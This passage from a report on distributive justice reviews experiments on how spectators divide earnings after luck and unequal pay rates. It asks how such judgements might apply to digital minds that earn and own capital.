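In the main experiment, workers chose how many tasks to complete, and chance set their pay at either 50 cents or 10 cents a task. Some workers learned their rate only after finishing, so both members of a pair had the same reason to work. Others learned it beforehand, and those promised 50 cents completed about three times as many tasks as those promised 10. Spectators could then divide each pair's earnings as they liked. They knew each worker's rate and whether the worker had learned it beforehand, but they weren't told how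 much the rates had affected effort.

Spectators gave no more to the badly paid worker who had known the rate in advance than to one who had done the same amount of work without knowing it. They would have given the first worker more if they had made allowance for discouragement. The sample was large enough to rule out even an extra 0.8% of the pair's total pay.

Ignorance of how strongly the rates affected effort does not explain this result. When Andre asked spectators to estimate the effect, they slightly overestimated it, and reminding them of it just before they decided made no difference. But spectators gave a worker more when they were told that this particular worker would have done more at the higher rate. Without such evidence, they judged workers by the work they had actually done.

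Even with this information, spectators disagreed. Andre estimates that 28% wanted to reward the effort each worker would have made in equal circumstances, which is what a luck egalitarian would probably recommend. Another 40% wanted to reward actual effort whatever its cause, 16% accepted any inequality, and 15% wanted equal pay. The shares depend partly on context, such as whether the unequal circumstances came from a fair process.

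The pattern also appeared in more realistic cases. One described a Black employee who did not work hard for a promotion that a racist boss would never have granted. In that case, 81% of readers called the circumstances unfair, but 96% considered the unequal outcome fair. For a person who grew up poor and made little effort in life, the figures were 73% and 82%.

Judgements like these could easily disadvantage a digital mind. A mind that earns 0.1 and cannot save has little reason to work harder than it must, while an owner of machines has good reason to look for new uses for them. Observers might then credit the owner with enterprise and blame the mind for lacking it.

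But digital minds might also provide evidence that spectators usually lack, of how someone would have acted with more money. Someone could run two copies of the same mind, give only one of them capital and compare what they do. If the richer copy started a business while the poorer one did only the minimum, people might accept that the poorer one's circumstances were holding it back. By Andre's estimates, the largest group of spectators would still reward each copy for what it had actually done.

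Andre also cites experiments showing how little it can take for people to see merit. In one, people saw workers as more responsible for a result when the workers had chosen between identical alternatives. This is troubling because people might likewise stop worrying about a digital mind's pay once it has chosen between two employers offering the same bare living. In another experiment, people rewarded workers for effort that somebody else had made and passed on to them. That tendency would help human heirs, and it fits Nozick's view that an inheritance is just if the giver was entitled to it.

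### How far common sense can support a theory

Experiments can test philosophers' claims about how people would react to a case. Mack, for example, expects nearly everyone to want to know how a distribution came about before judging it. The spectators treated the same split of $6 and $0 very differently depending on its source, which supports his claim. A utilitarian would have ignored the source, as Almås and colleagues point out. The evidence therefore favours Nozick's emphasis on history, even though most American and Norwegian spectators rejected the libertarian conclusion about luck.

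Evidence that most people accept a distribution does not establish that it is just. Many societies once accepted slavery. If more Norwegians than Chinese people object to a lottery prize, that alone does not make the prize unjust in Norway and just in China. Someone who believes that justice depends on local agreement might disagree, but that belief is a philosophical claim that no experiment on dividing $6 could establish.

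Andre's spectators changed their decisions when they learned a relevant fact about the worker, as a careful judge should. People who lost a tournament became more generous to losers without learning anything new about the losers they were judging, though they may have understood better what losing is like. Intuitions that vary with the judge's own fortunes are weaker support for any theory, including the egalitarian theories that this generosity favours.

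### Every judge so far has been human

People who would share a lottery prize between two humans might still deny that a digital mind is owed anything, for reasons unrelated to luck, such as doubting that it has moral status or thinking that humans should come first. Researchers could test this by keeping the same $6 and lottery but telling spectators that one worker was human and the other was a digital mind that owned itself and could spend the money. Comparing the results with those for two humans would separate attitudes to luck from attitudes to digital minds.

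Almås and colleagues review experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone in which people with more exposure to war shared more equally with members of their own group but not with outsiders. This gives some reason to expect people to judge unequal starts differently when digital minds are involved, since digital minds might fall outside the group that humans feel they should treat equally.

Human spectators would also have a personal stake, because a general rule that digital minds deserve an equal start could cost them a great deal, whereas splitting $6 between two strangers costs them nothing. When the students in Cappelen's experiment had their own money at stake, they kept an average of 73%, although any of the three fairness ideals would have justified keeping only half on average. In the United States, more educated spectators accepted more inequality, which Almås and colleagues consider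 consistent with a self-serving bias, but they found no such link in Norway.

In the case this report considers, every respondent is human and so belongs to the group that owns the capital. But many of them own hardly any of it, so their material interests may be closer to the digital minds' than to the richest humans'. They might still side with other humans, or fear that sharing with the minds would leave less for poor humans.

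Asking digital minds as well would correct only part of the bias. They would have the opposite interest, their creators might have trained them to give a convenient answer, and 10,000 copies of one mind would mostly report the same opinion.
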